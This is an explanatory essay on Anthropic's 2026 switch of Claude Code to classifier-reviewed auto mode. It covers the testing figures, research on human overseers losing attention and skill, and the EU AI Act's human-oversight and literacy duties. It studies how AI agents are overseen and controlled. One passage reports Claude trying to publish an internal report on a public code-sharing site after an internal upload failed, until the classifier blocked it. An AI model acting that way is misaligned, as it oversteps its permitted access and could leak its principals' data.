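By default, Claude Code users originally had to approve each file change or command. In 2026, Anthropic replaced that default in stages, by customer group. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review in March as a preview for Team plan customers, with Enterprise customers to follow within days. The company made it available to everyone in July.

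On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, starting a week later. Users with a pinned default kept it. Those who had set a different default without pinning it might see a single prompt inviting them to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps and would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

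After the change, people who had never touched the setting were no longer using the tool under the conditions in which they had learned it, while people with a pinned setting kept their earlier choice. Those with a pinned setting presumably include careful users who want to approve every action and impatient ones who had switched the checks off. Leaving people's choices alone is reasonable, but a pinned setting, like a standing permission, can remain after the reasons for it are gone. The one-time prompt is an easy way to make people reconsider, provided they don't dismiss it by reflex.

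Anthropic's main evidence for the change was the study in which 1,053 testers each faced one dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, of which the testers refused six, so having the testers review commands as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, possibly because the ones it missed were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

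The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. For example, two equally safe modes could each have six harmful sessions out of 1,000. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%.

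In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who has not seen a request for weeks then has to judge one in a session that is already going badly. She may be out of practice, or she may read it much more carefully than she would read the sixtieth request of the day. Anthropic's announcement includes no test of which happens.

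It also doesn't show whether people in auto mode read the finished code more closely or less. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the mode produced about 25% more pull requests. If their colleagues spend the same total time on review as before, each pull request gets about 20% less review time.

### What people should still check

One view is that people should keep approving an agent's actions, because somebody has to answer for the result and a person may notice a problem that the classifier wasn't designed to block. The evidence from Anthropic's testers is discouraging where approvals are frequent and look alike. A higher volume of approvals makes the problem worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list several ways that systems of multiple agents can fail, including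 oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

The evidence for human checking is better where people judge fewer, more varied items and learn what they missed. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught almost twice the share of hidden defects after they saw their results. Keeping human checks is therefore a reasonable policy for advisers who each read five drafts a week, but a poor one for a programmer who approves 100 commands a day.

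Anthropic's auto mode leaves routine actions to a classifier, but the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The miss rates support leaving routine actions to the classifier, which missed 11% of dangerous commands, while human testers missed 86%. At those rates, auto mode would let fewer dangerous commands through unless agents proposed nearly eight times as many.

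There is much less evidence that people would do well at the remaining part, reviewing plans. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but nobody has published a test with a dangerous step planted in a plan. Reviewers also can't tell from a plan what the agent will do if the plan fails. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved the upload would have had no warning. The classifier stopped the attempt. People who check only plans depend on the classifier to check whatever the agent improvises.

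In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. They want developers to redesign agents so that users must stop and think, for example by recording their own view before they see the agent's. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and remove productivity targets that punish careful review. Users who miss a deliberately planted error could be given a break or retraining.

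Mitchell and colleagues also warn that lax checking could perpetuate itself by changing the tool, though they do not show that this has happened. Developers train some models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may produce more output of that kind, which encourages more skimming. This lock-in could affect even new users who had never skimmed anything.

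Their central claim seems too strong as a general rule. Airport screeners' scores rose over years of testing with planted images of threats, though perhaps partly because the screeners became familiar with the images. Human review of AI-written code also became much more common in public software projects, which gives some support to the objection that people will adapt. Mitchell and colleagues reject that objection, arguing that agents act while search engines only return results, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their reply is partly convincing, since a project can require a review without making anyone read the code closely.

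Among the proposed remedies, having users answer before they see the AI's output has reduced overreliance in some experiments and failed in others, and hardly anyone has tested rotation or enforced breaks with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter reviews or fewer disagreements with the agent, as signs that users are deferring to it too readily. Both would also appear if the agent improved and users noticed, so telling the two cases apart requires a measure of missed errors. As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well.

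The redesign position overlaps with Anthropic's more than the paper's title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automating checks that need no judgement, and want people to review finished batches of related work. They disagree with Anthropic mainly over what employers should do with the time automation saves. Anthropic emphasises longer autonomous runs and more output, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would use some of the time to keep people able to oversee the agent. On present evidence, it makes sense to take routine approvals away from people, but an employer who does so still needs to measure how well people check what is left.

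### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and on staff training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the oversight rules and softened the training rules. In the Act's terms, a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses it at work.

| Duty | Applies from | Must anyone measure how well people check? |
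|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in softer form since 27 July 2026 | No |
| Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| Deployers of high-risk systems assign competent overseers and monitor the system (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

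The earlier date covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Both dates appear in the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. As of December 2026, the duties on human oversight are not yet in force. When they take effect, they will cover systems already in use only if further conditions are met, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Staff could therefore keep using an older system, and keep their early habits with it, without these duties applying.

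The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but in the Berlin experiments, people who had only heard that an automated aid could fail checked less than people who had seen it fail.

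The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. A second person helps only if both people actually check the match. If each independently catches 80% of false matches, together they miss 4%. If the second simply agrees with the first, they miss 20%, although the paperwork is the same.

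The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months. The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or when they must be reassessed, though a regulator could argue that an organisation can't know whether its overseers are still competent without testing them.

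The duty on AI literacy applies to all AI systems, and is probably the only one of the three that would cover the policy team's drafting tool. It originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Even then, the European Commission advised that they did not have to measure what their employees knew. The amended duty requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular.

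National regulators can recommend more than the law requires. In *AI literacy*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) advises organisations to keep records of their training, evaluate it regularly and offer refreshers when systems or their uses change. An employer could follow this advice either by planting errors in AI output six months after the training or by giving a quiz. In earlier phishing research, gains in quiz scores faded within months.

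Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank or other financial institution that already follows EU rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the duty to monitor a high-risk system. It must keep the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires. This avoids making banks run two monitoring systems, but it adds no requirement to check whether staff still catch errors after the first months. The Act leaves banks and their financial regulators to decide whether existing controls should include such tests.
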